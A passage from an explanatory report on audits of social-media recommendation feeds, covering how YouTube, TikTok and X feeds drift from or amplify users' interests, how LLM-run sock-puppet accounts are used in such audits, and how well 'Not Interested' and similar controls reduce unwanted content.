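False positives push the figure back up. If the classifier also mistakes 5% of all other videos for bread, it adds 0.05 × 60%, or 3 points, and the audit reports 35%. The same classifier distorts other shares differently:

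| True share of bread videos | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 80% | 65% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 6.5% |

A real fall from 80% to 10% therefore appears as a fall from 65% to 12.5%, and the audit understates the drift by a quarter. The problem is worse for rare content. When only 2% of the feed is about bread, three quarters of the videos the classifier labels as bread are about something else.

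If the model that labels the videos has constant error rates, its mistakes can make a trend look smaller but can't create one. The error rates may change, though, as a feed drifts towards different material. In KInIT's advertising audit, the feeds of accounts interested in politics filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics. The model labelled some of these videos badly, and human annotators also found them hard, so the researchers dropped the topic from the analysis. The model correctly identified the type of advert in about 90% of 113 videos from the remaining topics.

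Pecher and colleagues reported higher accuracy, at 95% to 98% on topic and 90% to 100% on which side a video took. But they collected the test videos through searches, which may return clearer examples than a feed does. Dagtas and colleagues checked 100 of their labels by hand and agreed with more than 85%. Their model saw only titles, and many short videos have titles that reveal very little.

In both audits the labels also controlled what the accounts watched, so one mistake could lead to others. If the model labels a cake video as bread, the account watches it to the end, the feed supplies more cake videos like it, and the model may label those as bread too. The audit would then report that the feed matched the request. People could catch this by watching a random sample of videos from late in the session.

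### Separating the user's choices from the system's

A sock puppet shows how a feed responds to a scripted viewing rule, but not what a real person would have watched without the feed's suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by using recorded viewing histories from a panel of American internet users.

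The researchers took 120 consecutive videos from one person's history and set up four accounts. In the learning phase, all four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. In the observation phase, one account kept replaying the person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's suggestions instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

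The researchers scored each video by how partisan its channel was. They then calculated:

preference = experience − algorithm

"Experience" is the average score of the videos the person watched, and "algorithm" is the average for an account that followed suggestions. Suppose the person's videos average 0.20 and the account following the top suggestion averages 0.12. The difference, 0.08, is what the person's own choices added. A negative difference would mean that the suggestions were more partisan than the person's own viewing.

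The researchers ran this for 125 histories, most of them from viewers of far-right channels. Under all three rules, the accounts that followed suggestions watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those the people had watched. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. This is compatible with earlier audits that found biased recommendations on YouTube, because a recommendation can be partisan and still be milder than what the viewer would have picked.

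In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist would watch. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after the accounts had watched 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. An auditor who recorded only the sidebar would have overestimated how quickly YouTube responds to a change in viewing.

"Preference" is slightly too strong a word here, because these people's histories came from YouTube, and its recommendations had probably influenced what they watched and perhaps what they liked. The subtraction removes the effect of following suggestions from the sixtieth video onwards, but not any tastes that earlier suggestions had helped form.

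The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and it describes YouTube in early 2023. Measuring a feed's partisanship is also different from measuring how well it follows a request. If someone had explicitly asked for far-right videos, a feed that became more moderate would have drifted from that request.

The same design could measure how far a feed departs from a request if researchers scored videos by topic instead. Audits of feed controls already use a similar design, in which two accounts share a history and only one uses the control being tested.

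### Running old audits again

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok, mainly one published by Boeker and Urman in 2022 and one by Vombatkere and colleagues from 2024. The work took about nine person-months. One team's code was no longer available, and the other's lacked essential parts. The old software didn't work on TikTok's redesigned pages, which changed several more times during the study. About one item in four was now an advert. TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and fifteen afterwards, and it blocked accounts in Italy so quickly that the researchers dropped Italy from the study.

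Each test paired a baseline account with one that differed in only one way, such as its location or whether it liked certain videos. Accounts normally went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

Several earlier findings did not replicate in 2025. Watching had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas earlier audits had found that following a creator had the most influence and that watching had about as much effect as liking. Accounts that played videos four times shifted their feeds much more than accounts that watched once, although the earlier audits had found little added effect from watching more than 75% of a video. About 36% of videos matched the account's interests, which was still within the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

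TikTok may have changed its system in the meantime. Another possible explanation is that, in some of the original tests, the accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos, which would have signaled to TikTok the opposite of what the researchers intended.

Liking may have looked weak in the new audit because TikTok never registered the likes. After the audit, the researchers used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing history was almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website, while TikTok recorded actions in the mobile app as expected. Pecher and colleagues also used the website for their later audit, so their accounts may have influenced the feed mainly by watching.

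The choice of measure also affected whether location seemed to have a large or a moderate effect on the same TikTok feeds. Under the strict hashtag comparison, the feeds of most accounts outside the United States were about a tenth as similar to the American feeds as the American feeds were to each other. When the researchers instead counted two videos as similar if they had any matching hashtag, including partial matches such as "cat" and "cutecat", similarity to the American feeds was about 65% for the foreign accounts and 80% to 90% for the American ones.

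### Accounts run by language models

Scripts break when a platform moves a button, and they make every simulated user behave alike. Several groups now use language models to operate the accounts instead. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues describe a system that learns to search, tap and swipe from a person's demonstrations. It recognises buttons by their appearance as well as their position, which should spare auditors some of the repairs that slowed the TikTok study. The system then acts as a user with set interests. To detect a narrowing feed, it counts recommendations on the chosen topic before and after the account spends time on it, and divides the increase by the total number of items. The paper calls the agents' behaviour human-like but reports no comparison with real users.

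The largest trial so far took place on X in November 2024, just after the US presidential election. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts based on 14 invented people, each with a detailed background and political outlook. GPT-4o read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

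Each invented person had 80 accounts. Twenty served as a baseline, and each of the others differed from it in one visible detail: apparent age, gender or location. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so if accounts showing a different age got different feeds, the displayed age was the likely reason. Averaged over all 14 people, these details had no clear effect. There were signs that the same change moved different people's feeds in opposite directions, which an average would hide.

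Every account also served as its own baseline, because it used both X's ranked feed and the chronological feed of accounts it followed. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the ranked feed, rising from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Political posts were 14% more common, rising from 38% to about 43%, which is a larger change in percentage points and so in what a user sees. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison covers everything that changes when a user switches feeds, not just the order of the posts. Like the Twitter survey, the trial predates X's current ranking system.

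Such agents may not behave like people, and *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that this needs testing before anyone relies on the results. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it by recording two people watching 1,719 short videos and asking language models to predict how long each person would watch. On an error scale from 0 to 2, a model that had only a description of the first person scored 1.161. A model also trained on that person's recorded behaviour scored 0.617, and removing the description raised its error only slightly, to 0.633.

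Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result casts some doubt on audits that rely on written descriptions, because nearly all the realism in this test came from real viewing data. Even the trained model was off by about five seconds per video for a person who watched for eight seconds on average.

Morosini and colleagues reply that their method needs only behaviour that is consistent across accounts and realistic enough for X to personalise the feed, not a faithful imitation of a human. That is a fair defence of the comparisons between accounts with the same instructions, where any oddities of GPT-4o should largely cancel out. It is a weaker defence of the measured gap between X's two feeds, because the size of that gap may depend on how the agents engaged, as the researchers acknowledge.

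The agents' instructions encouraged each one to act on at least one post in five. The two people in the *PersonaAct* recordings liked 6.5% of videos and hardly ever commented or shared. The agents and the people used different platforms, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the agents probably interacted with posts more often than most users do. Each agent also stayed on a post for as long as GPT-4o took to reply. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect on TikTok, so GPT-4o's response time would influence what TikTok showed an agent built this way.

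## What audits found when accounts kept showing interest in one topic

A feed doesn't always show more of a topic that an account keeps watching. On TikTok, the feeds of accounts that engaged with gaming videos soon became about two thirds gaming. On YouTube Shorts, simulated viewers who started from a video about the South China Sea dispute saw almost nothing more about it. Much of this difference comes from how much interest the accounts showed on each platform. But TikTok also treated some topics very differently from others when accounts behaved the same way.

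### Losing the topic on YouTube Shorts

For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel collected 685,842 videos from YouTube's feed of short videos. They started from 2,124 videos about territorial disputes in the South China Sea, 281 about Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, and 2,137 from YouTube's general categories, such as music and sports. They opened each starting video in a fresh browser, with no login, cookies or viewing history, and scrolled through 50 recommendations. They did this three times, once watching every video for 3 seconds, once for 15 seconds and once for up to a minute.

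GPT-4o rated how relevant each video was to the starting topic. Average relevance fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, regardless of viewing time, and entertainment made up most of the feed from then on. Sequences that started from the general categories changed much less because most videos in those categories were already entertainment. The recommended videos also had far more views, likes and comments than the starting videos, and a more cheerful tone. The result on tone is less reliable because GPT-4o identified the right emotion only about two thirds of the time in tests on existing datasets.

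The researchers concluded that longer viewing does not keep a feed on a political topic. But their simulated viewers watched every video in a sequence for the same length of time, so their watch times gave YouTube no indication of which topics they preferred. The only sign of interest in the South China Sea was the starting video.

Dagtas and colleagues, at the same research centre, did vary viewing time, having simulated viewers watch each video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds depending on how relevant its title was to the topic. For all four topics, the table compares the area under the relevance curve, out of about 100, for these viewers with the area for viewers who skipped everything.

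| Topic | Every video skipped after 3 seconds | Relevant videos watched for longer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's role in the world | 8.10 | 15.92 | 97% |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 24% |
| China's role in the world | 5.14 | 12.88 | 151% |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 | 14% |

Showing interest raised the relevance of recommendations for every topic, but far more for broad ones. The bigger audit did not test broad topics, so the two audits disagree less than they seem to. On the South China Sea, the one topic they share, both found very few relevant recommendations, and selective viewing raised relevance by less than one point out of 100.

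A broad topic is easier to stay on because more videos count as relevant. Videos about Chinese loans, warships or diplomacy could all relate to China's role in the world, but few would concern the South China Sea. Viewers interested in a broad topic might also come across more relevant videos and so have more chances to show interest. Those extra chances can't be the whole explanation, because the two China topics had nearly the same relevance when viewers skipped everything (5.14 and 5.06). The supply of suitable videos probably matters, and how finely YouTube sorts them may matter too, but Dagtas and colleagues tested neither. They also did not control for trending videos or time of day.

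Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared what the videos looked like instead of rating their relevance. They took 500 starting videos on the South China Sea and 500 from general categories, followed ten recommendations from each, and used a model to place still frames and captions on a map where similar items are close together. The South China Sea videos started in a tight cluster, but their recommendations scattered widely. Caption variance was 18 times as large for the recommendations as for the starting videos, compared with six times for general content. Distances on the map are only a rough guide to similarity, but the result agrees with the relevance ratings and doesn't depend on them.

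None of these simulated viewers searched for anything on YouTube before the feed began. The researchers collected the starting videos with a separate tool and opened each one directly. The results show how little one video affects the feed when the viewer is unknown, not whether a feed abandons a topic that someone has clearly asked for.

### Filling the feed on TikTok

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, gave the platform far more evidence of each account's interests. They ran 42 American accounts between June and August 2024, with an interest in gaming, food or both. Each account watched about 3,000 videos over roughly a week. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to check each video's description and hashtags against the account's interest. The account liked matching videos, replayed them up to three times and followed their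 creators. It skipped other videos after 5% to 10% of their length.

The researchers used a statistical method for detecting sudden changes to find the point at which matching videos became much more common.

| Account's interest | Average number of videos before the increase | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Gaming and food | 93 | 67.2% |

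Most feeds changed within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Baumann and colleagues tried to run accounts with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok detected and removed them. The researchers instead checked how often a topic appeared for accounts interested in something else. Food videos, for example, made up between 2.3% and 3.6% of the feeds of the first five gaming accounts. A passing trend in food videos could not plausibly explain the gap between those figures and 52%.

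Once the gaming feeds had changed, they were a steady mix of about two gaming videos to one of something else. The topic of one video hardly affected the topic of the next. The next video was about gaming 68.4% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video. Food feeds were less steady and moved more often between periods with many food videos and periods with few.

The audit, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, focused on the trade-off between amplification and exploration. The researchers measured exploration by dividing the number of different hashtags an account had seen by the total number, counting repeats. Accounts that had seen more videos matching their interests had seen less variety. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming accounts, −0.80 for food accounts and −0.71 for accounts with both interests, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

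Some of this correlation is built into the measure. Gaming videos tend to carry the same few gaming hashtags, so a feed with more gaming repeats more hashtags even if the rest of it is as varied as before. The correlation shows that a favoured topic displaces other topics, but not that TikTok also narrowed the remaining third of the feed.

### Cooking in place of vaccines and climate change

The gaming and food accounts showed TikTok what they wanted only by reacting to videos. Pecher and colleagues came closer to testing how TikTok responds to a request, because their accounts searched for a topic before opening the feed. Thirty-two of the accounts searched for cooking and one polarising topic, and watched 25 videos on each. Matching videos soon made up about 70% of their feeds.

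That figure is similar to the gaming result, but almost all the matching videos were about cooking. Only the accounts interested in US politics saw even a small number of videos on their polarising topic. After three days, the accounts searched for the polarising topic again and watched another 25 videos about it, but this made hardly any difference.

Another 32 accounts, eight for each of the four topics, searched only for their polarising topic. The table shows how many videos on that topic then appeared in their feeds over up to 15 days, along with the combined popularity of the ten most common hashtags in the topic's videos.

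| Topic searched for | Videos on the topic in the feeds | Popularity of its hashtags |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 million |
| Flat-earth theories | 735 | 0.6 million |
| Vaccination | 126 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 million |

An appendix to the paper gives lower counts, including 3,010 for politics and 3 for climate change, but the topics come in the same order.

After the first day, videos of interest quickly rose to between 60% and 80% of the politics feeds, and political videos stayed well ahead of cooking for the rest of the audit. Around the third and sixth days, the share of videos of interest dropped to about 20% and then recovered, which the researchers interpret as TikTok trying out other material. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. The vaccination and climate feeds began with mostly unrelated videos and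 ended up dominated by cooking.

These accounts also liked every cooking video that appeared, which helped to bring in more recipes, so this doesn't by itself show that TikTok steers people from controversial subjects towards recipes. A vaccination account, meanwhile, had few chances to show interest in vaccines again.

The confound doesn't explain the differences between topics, though, because the politics accounts also liked cooking videos and their feeds stayed political. An interest in cooking also can't easily explain why eight accounts that had each just watched 25 climate videos received only six more in total.

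Popularity doesn't explain the differences between topics well either. Vaccination hashtags were almost as popular as political ones, yet the politics accounts got about 40 times as many videos on their topic. Flat-earth hashtags were the least popular, but flat-earth accounts got more videos on their topic than vaccination accounts did. However, the popularity totals count everything posted under a hashtag, while a recommender may need a supply of recent videos that it is allowed to promote.

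TikTok's rules may have limited that supply. While choosing search terms, the researchers often found that TikTok blocked searches about climate change with a message that the topic was unavailable. If the platform also keeps such videos out of the main feed, it is deliberately departing from the request, for reasons other than engagement or a failure to track the account's interests.

A policy against misinformation would explain the vaccination results fairly well, since accounts looking for anti-vaccine videos got only about two videos on the topic in 15 days, fewer than accounts looking for pro-vaccine ones. It doesn't explain the flat-earth results well. Accounts that had searched for videos debunking the theory got about eight videos on the topic. Accounts that had searched for the theory itself got many more, and more of them were debunking videos than the first group received.

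One interest can also crowd out another when neither is controversial. In the audit by Baumann and colleagues, the accounts interested in both gaming and food treated the two topics identically, but the later feed was about 49% gaming and 18% food. The researchers did not test why, but they suggest that other users may engage more with gaming, that TikTok may have more gaming videos, or that gaming may be easier to recognise. For someone with two interests, the overall share of matching videos can stay high even when few videos match one of the interests.

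### Why the results differ

The Shorts viewers had no history and mostly gave YouTube weak signals or none, whereas the TikTok accounts kept the same identity for a week or more and responded strongly to every match. A recommender with no data on a viewer can do little except offer what most people like. That would explain why recommendations on Shorts went straight from the South China Sea to popular entertainment.

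Like counts on TikTok support this reading. As the share of matching videos rose, the videos in the feed got fewer likes on average and became longer. The feeds shifted from hits to less popular videos on each account's subject, the opposite of what happened on Shorts. Popular entertainment may therefore be more a default, shown at the start and when the system has no strong evidence of another interest, than something the system steers everyone towards.

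An audit in which accounts stopped showing interest partway through supports the same conclusion. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs. In most of them, the account first watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from channels supporting one American party. After a day's pause, it watched every video in the main feed for up to ten seconds, whatever the subject. Political videos became much more common right after this seeding and then gradually rarer, but they stayed more common than in the feeds of unseeded accounts. The decline could be a reasonable response, since TikTok was no longer getting signs that the account preferred politics.

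Election Analysis' *TikTok's For You Page recommendations during the Scottish Parliament election* reports that an account that sought out news got less over 11 days from established news outlets and independent commentators, and more from non-political influencers, ordinary citizens, parties and politicians. The report also cites Northwestern University research that found TikTok avoids recommending news even to accounts that show a strong interest in it. A single account is weak evidence for a trend, though, particularly during an election campaign, when parties post more.

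Topic is a separate influence, because different signals can't explain why the same audit found such different results for climate change and US politics. No team ran matching accounts on both platforms, so nobody can say how much of the contrast between Shorts and TikTok comes from the companies' systems and how much from the audits' designs.

### Extremes or entertainment

The best-known claim about drift is that recommendations lead people from moderate to extreme content. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a recent review of research on radicalisation, traces the claim's fame to an article in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer". Early audits gave the claim some support. For example, one found routes from milder channels to far-right ones. The claim became harder to defend after YouTube changed its recommender in about 2019, and some later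 studies found the recommender sending viewers towards mainstream media.

In 2023, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran the largest test, using 100,000 sock-puppet accounts, for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. To train each account, they had it watch 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The account then opened one more video from the training set and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on which politicians and other partisan figures were followed by the people who had shared it on Twitter.

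The videos became only slightly more extreme. The average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts. More moderate accounts showed no such trend.

These averages are weaker evidence against radicalisation than they look. They include only videos in the account's own category, and the two outer categories cover scores from 0.6 to 1 in either direction. The average for very-right accounts could not have risen by more than 0.23, even if every video had scored 1. The averages also can't show a moderate viewer moving into a more extreme category.

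The researchers also used two measures that can capture larger movements. For very-right accounts, very-right videos made up a 37% larger share of recommendations at the end of the trail than at the start, while very-left accounts saw no comparable increase. Across all accounts, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. It then fell, possibly because the lists covered fewer of the channels recommended at later steps. About 36% of accounts received at least one recommendation from a listed channel.

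So on YouTube in the early 2020s, an account that followed recommendations was fairly likely to encounter such a channel, but such channels did not fill its feed. The accounts accepted every recommendation, whereas in the experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, heavy viewers of far-right content had chosen more partisan videos than YouTube suggested.

Recommendations don't always drift towards entertainment either. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of YouTube's news section in France during the presidential campaign of early 2022. In more than 12,000 sessions, a browser with no history opened a random news video, played it for about five minutes and let autoplay choose the next four videos. Politically engaged content and creators native to YouTube appeared disproportionately often, at the expense of newspapers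 and radio stations. Among politicians, those on the far left and far right were especially visible.

The imbalance was there from the first step and later steps mostly preserved it, so this wasn't drift. It suggests that the pool of videos matters. An unknown viewer gets popular entertainment when YouTube recommends from everything it has, but if the session starts in a news section during an election, videos of a combative politician may compete best. Figeac and colleagues think such politicians suit a system that ranks by engagement, but their audit measured only what YouTube showed, not why.

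In the 2024 audit of TikTok, accounts seeded with Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic-seeded accounts saw, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% of those that Republican-seeded accounts saw.

In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt in the feeds of four accounts that engaged equally with both sides. Left-leaning videos made up about 85% of the political videos in their feeds at the start and about 90% nine days later. The sample was very small, and the researchers think current events may have produced the tilt. Both results may reflect which political videos were circulating at the time more than any lasting bias in TikTok's system.

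### Drift and over-delivery

The vaccination and climate feeds departed most clearly from a request, since those accounts had searched for their topics and got very little on them. But that shortage began on the first day, so it was not itself drift. The main change over the following days was a growing share of cooking, to which the accounts contributed. The flat-earth feeds fit the definition of drift better because they first showed more of the requested topic before cooking overtook it, though the accounts contributed to that change too. The Shorts audits show a feed leaving a topic even faster, but only after a single video and without a request.

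The gaming and food feeds moved towards the topic, and so did the political feeds that held steady. The audits can't easily show whether the feeds delivered too much, because a scripted account likes every gaming video it is shown, however many there are. A person might enjoy a few gaming videos in an evening but be dismayed if they filled two thirds of the feed a week later. To measure over-delivery, an audit would need accounts scripted to stop responding after a certain amount, or people who can say how much they wanted.

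According to *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review of the research, Griffiths and colleagues analysed more than a million videos from the viewing records of TikTok users who had agreed to share them. Users with eating disorders got disproportionately more videos about dieting, exercise and appearance, and more that promoted eating disorders. Their likes did not explain the difference. Some of these users may have been trying to avoid such videos, in which case TikTok was showing them too many videos based on an interest it had inferred, not one they had asked for. But researchers can't use viewing records to fully separate what people sought out from what TikTok added.

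### Whether engagement is the cause

All of these results are compatible with ranking for engagement, but none of the audits shows that it is the cause. The evidence for it on Shorts is that recommended videos had more views, likes and comments than the starting videos. But YouTube's recommendations themselves bring videos more views, so the videos' popularity may be partly a result of the ranking. YouTube would probably also show popular videos to a viewer it has little data on if it ranked by predicted satisfaction, since popularity is the best available predictor of satisfaction too.

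As TikTok feeds filled with gaming or food, the videos in them had fewer likes. This rules out only a very crude version of the engagement explanation, in which the system always favors the most-liked videos. A system that predicts how a particular viewer will react can rank an obscure gaming video above a popular one. Baumann and colleagues list engagement as one of several possible reasons why gaming did better than food, and had no way of choosing between them.

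Ibrahim and colleagues made the most serious attempt to test engagement as an explanation, in their case for the partisan imbalance. They built 48 models that recommended videos using only visible measures such as likes, comments, plays and the size of a channel's following. The real imbalance was much larger than the models predicted. Even the combination of measures that most favoured Republican videos would have had to favour them 9.4 times as strongly to account for the imbalance.

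This is good evidence that public popularity did not cause the imbalance. It does not show whether engagement as TikTok measures it did, because TikTok does not publish how long people watch each video, which is among the signals that influence its feed most. The seeding may also have contributed. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, so TikTok could have placed the accounts in different kinds of audience before their politics affected the recommendations.

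TikTok's content rules are at least as plausible a cause of the missing climate videos as engagement-based ranking. An outsider can't separate the two by watching the feed, because either a ban on recommending a video or a low predicted viewing time could keep it out. Telling them apart would require TikTok's records of which videos it considered for these accounts and how it scored them.

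## What happens when users tell a feed to stop

Pressing "Not Interested" under a video is the clearest request a feed receives. A search may be idle curiosity, and a half-watched video could mean many things, but someone who presses the button has just seen an example of what they don't want and made an effort to reject it. Most of the audits above tested what happens when an account shows interest in a topic. Researchers have also tested how much of a topic disappears when a user rejects it, and whether it stays away.

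### YouTube's controls in 2022

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran what is probably the largest test of this kind. For its 2022 study *Does this button work?*, 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded what YouTube recommended to them. In a randomised experiment, volunteers clicked "Stop Recommending" to reject videos, and Mozilla measured how well four of YouTube's controls kept similar videos out of their later recommendations.

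| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen nine similar videos in a week would still see eight after using "Not interested". Few people would notice that difference, which may be why many of those Mozilla surveyed felt the controls did nothing. Mozilla called the effect "meager" and recommended that YouTube give users' feedback more weight.

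YouTube objected to the method. A spokesperson said at the time that the company's controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not taken account of how YouTube's systems work. Mozilla counted a recommendation as unwanted if it resembled a video the person had rejected, and based its percentages on pairs of videos that research assistants compared. A control could therefore count as failing even when it worked as described. "Don't recommend channel", for example, applies to only one channel, but a similar video from another channel would still count as unwanted.

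The objection is less convincing for "Not interested". If the button applies only to the video on the screen, it does very little, and if it also applies to similar videos, preventing 11% of them is a poor result. Users can't tell from the label which meaning YouTube intends. Mozilla's figures are best read as measuring how far the buttons fell short of users' expectations.

The kinds of videos people rejected also came back over time. In December 2021, one volunteer removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Similar medical stories appeared within a week, including one about a student who ate 108 gummy antacids, and they were still appearing three months later. Another participant complained that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long".

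That could explain why the videos returned, but the volunteers also kept using YouTube as they pleased. The person who rejected the cookie dough video may have watched a few of the later ones, which could have led YouTube to recommend more. Following a single user over several months can't show whether the rejection wore off or later viewing outweighed it.

### Copying an account's history

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several accounts that have the same past and then behave differently, like those Hosseinmardi and colleagues used on YouTube. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues at Northeastern University (2026) created such accounts on TikTok with a method they call "cloning". They recorded which videos one account had watched and skipped in its feed, then replayed that history on a new account.

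To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. The next 200 videos TikTok selected for each clone contained about as much cooking as the original account's, and considerably more than those for three accounts with no history. The clones did not get identical feeds, because TikTok's recommendations are partly random.

The audit also used TikTok's mobile app, whereas most earlier audits had used the website, where TikTok had failed to register many likes.

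Kaplan and colleagues tested cooking, fitness and sports betting in five runs each. Every run had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then browsed its feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

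In the second phase, clones of this account signaled a loss of interest. Some skipped every video. Others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested", an option TikTok offers in the share menu or after a long press on the video. In the third phase, half of these accounts started watching videos on the topic again.

### Skipping against pressing the button

A preliminary test compared three responses to cooking videos, using two cloned accounts for each. Cooking filled 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". Compared with watching, skipping cut cooking by nearly half and pressing the button cut it by 84%, to a level not significantly different from that of an account with no history.

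Without clones, the effect of skipping would have looked larger. Cooking made up 44.5% of a cooking account's feed in the first phase, so a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that skipping cut cooking's share by almost two thirds. But the share was also below 44.5% for the clones that kept watching cooking, so skipping can't have caused the whole fall.

To check that a difference was larger than chance would produce, the researchers used a two-proportion z-test. Each pair of clones saw 400 videos in total. Of these, 122 were about cooking for the accounts that kept watching and 64 for the accounts that skipped. If behaviour made no difference, both groups would share one underlying rate, which the test estimates by pooling them:

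pooled share = (122 + 64)/800 = 0.2325

standard error = √(0.2325 × 0.7675 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.02987

z = (0.305 − 0.16)/0.02987 ≈ 4.9

The observed difference is 4.9 times as large as the typical chance difference. It needed to be only about 2.6 times as large to be statistically significant at the 99% confidence level the researchers used. For the difference between the button and skipping, the same ratio is about 5.2.

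However, the test assumes the 400 videos are independent, and they aren't. They all came from two accounts, and how an account reacts to one video affects the next. If the 400 videos carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, z would halve to 2.4 and the result would miss the threshold.

The fifteen full runs are better evidence that the button works because each used new accounts. Both pressing "Not Interested" and skipping generally reduced how much of the topic the feed showed over time. The button reduced it significantly more than skipping did in three of five runs for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for sports betting. In the remaining five runs, skipping worked about as well.

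These results look much better than YouTube's 11%, but the two studies measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers rejected particular videos when they chose to. The TikTok accounts were more persistent than most people would be: they rejected every video that the researchers' classifier placed in a topic, over 200 videos in a row, and developed no new interests to replace the old one. As Kaplan and colleagues point out, a reduction can be statistically significant and still disappoint someone who expected the topic to disappear.

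The accounts that pressed the button had to watch each video first, which would normally count as a sign of interest. TikTok evidently gave the press more weight than the viewing just before it. The harder test is whether a press still affects the feed after the user stops pressing and starts watching.

### When the account starts watching again

In the third phase, one account in each pair kept skipping or pressing, while the other went back to watching every video on the topic. The researchers recorded a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than the other.

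| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Of 15 accounts, 11 relapsed after skipping and 5 after pressing the button, all of them after they had resumed watching the topic. No account in the study stopped pressing and then ignored the topic, so the results can't show whether a rejection wears off by itself. Some descriptions of the study don't make this clear. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that rejected topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping", which suggests that they return once a user stops pressing the button. The paper's abstract is similarly imprecise, since it refers to accounts that "cease to indicate disinterest".

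A relapse could also be small. If the twin that kept rejecting cooking saw 10 cooking videos in 200, the other account needed only 25 to count as relapsed. Someone whose feed was one-eighth cooking might not feel that the topic had taken over again, although some feeds in the study filled up much more than that.

The lower count after pressing could mean that TikTok keeps a lasting record of the rejection. A simpler possible explanation is that the button removed more of the topic than skipping did, so an account that resumed watching probably had fewer videos on which to show renewed interest. The researchers limited each phase to 200 videos partly because they worried that too much negative feedback would leave no topic videos for the third phase. Sports betting is also rarer on TikTok than cooking and subject to tighter rules, which could explain why it returned least often.

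Whether five relapses in fifteen runs is too many depends on why the user started watching again. If the user had changed their mind about cooking, TikTok responded too slowly in the other ten runs, but if the user was trying to give up betting and had a bad evening, even one relapse is too many. The scripted accounts behaved identically in both cases, so TikTok would have had the same evidence.

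### Controls that accept topics and sentences

When someone presses "Not Interested" on a video, the platform has to infer what they disliked. They may have disliked the subject or found the video too loud. Newer controls let people name what they want more or less of.

Meta introduced one of these, called Your Algorithm, for Instagram's short videos in the United States in December 2025. Mediaweek's *Instagram unveils game changing algorithm hack for users and brands* describes a dashboard that lists the interests Instagram has inferred from a person's viewing and engagement and lets them choose to see more or less of each. Meta extended the tool to Instagram's main feed and Explore page in June 2026. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in a post reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide that the company was also working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of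 content.

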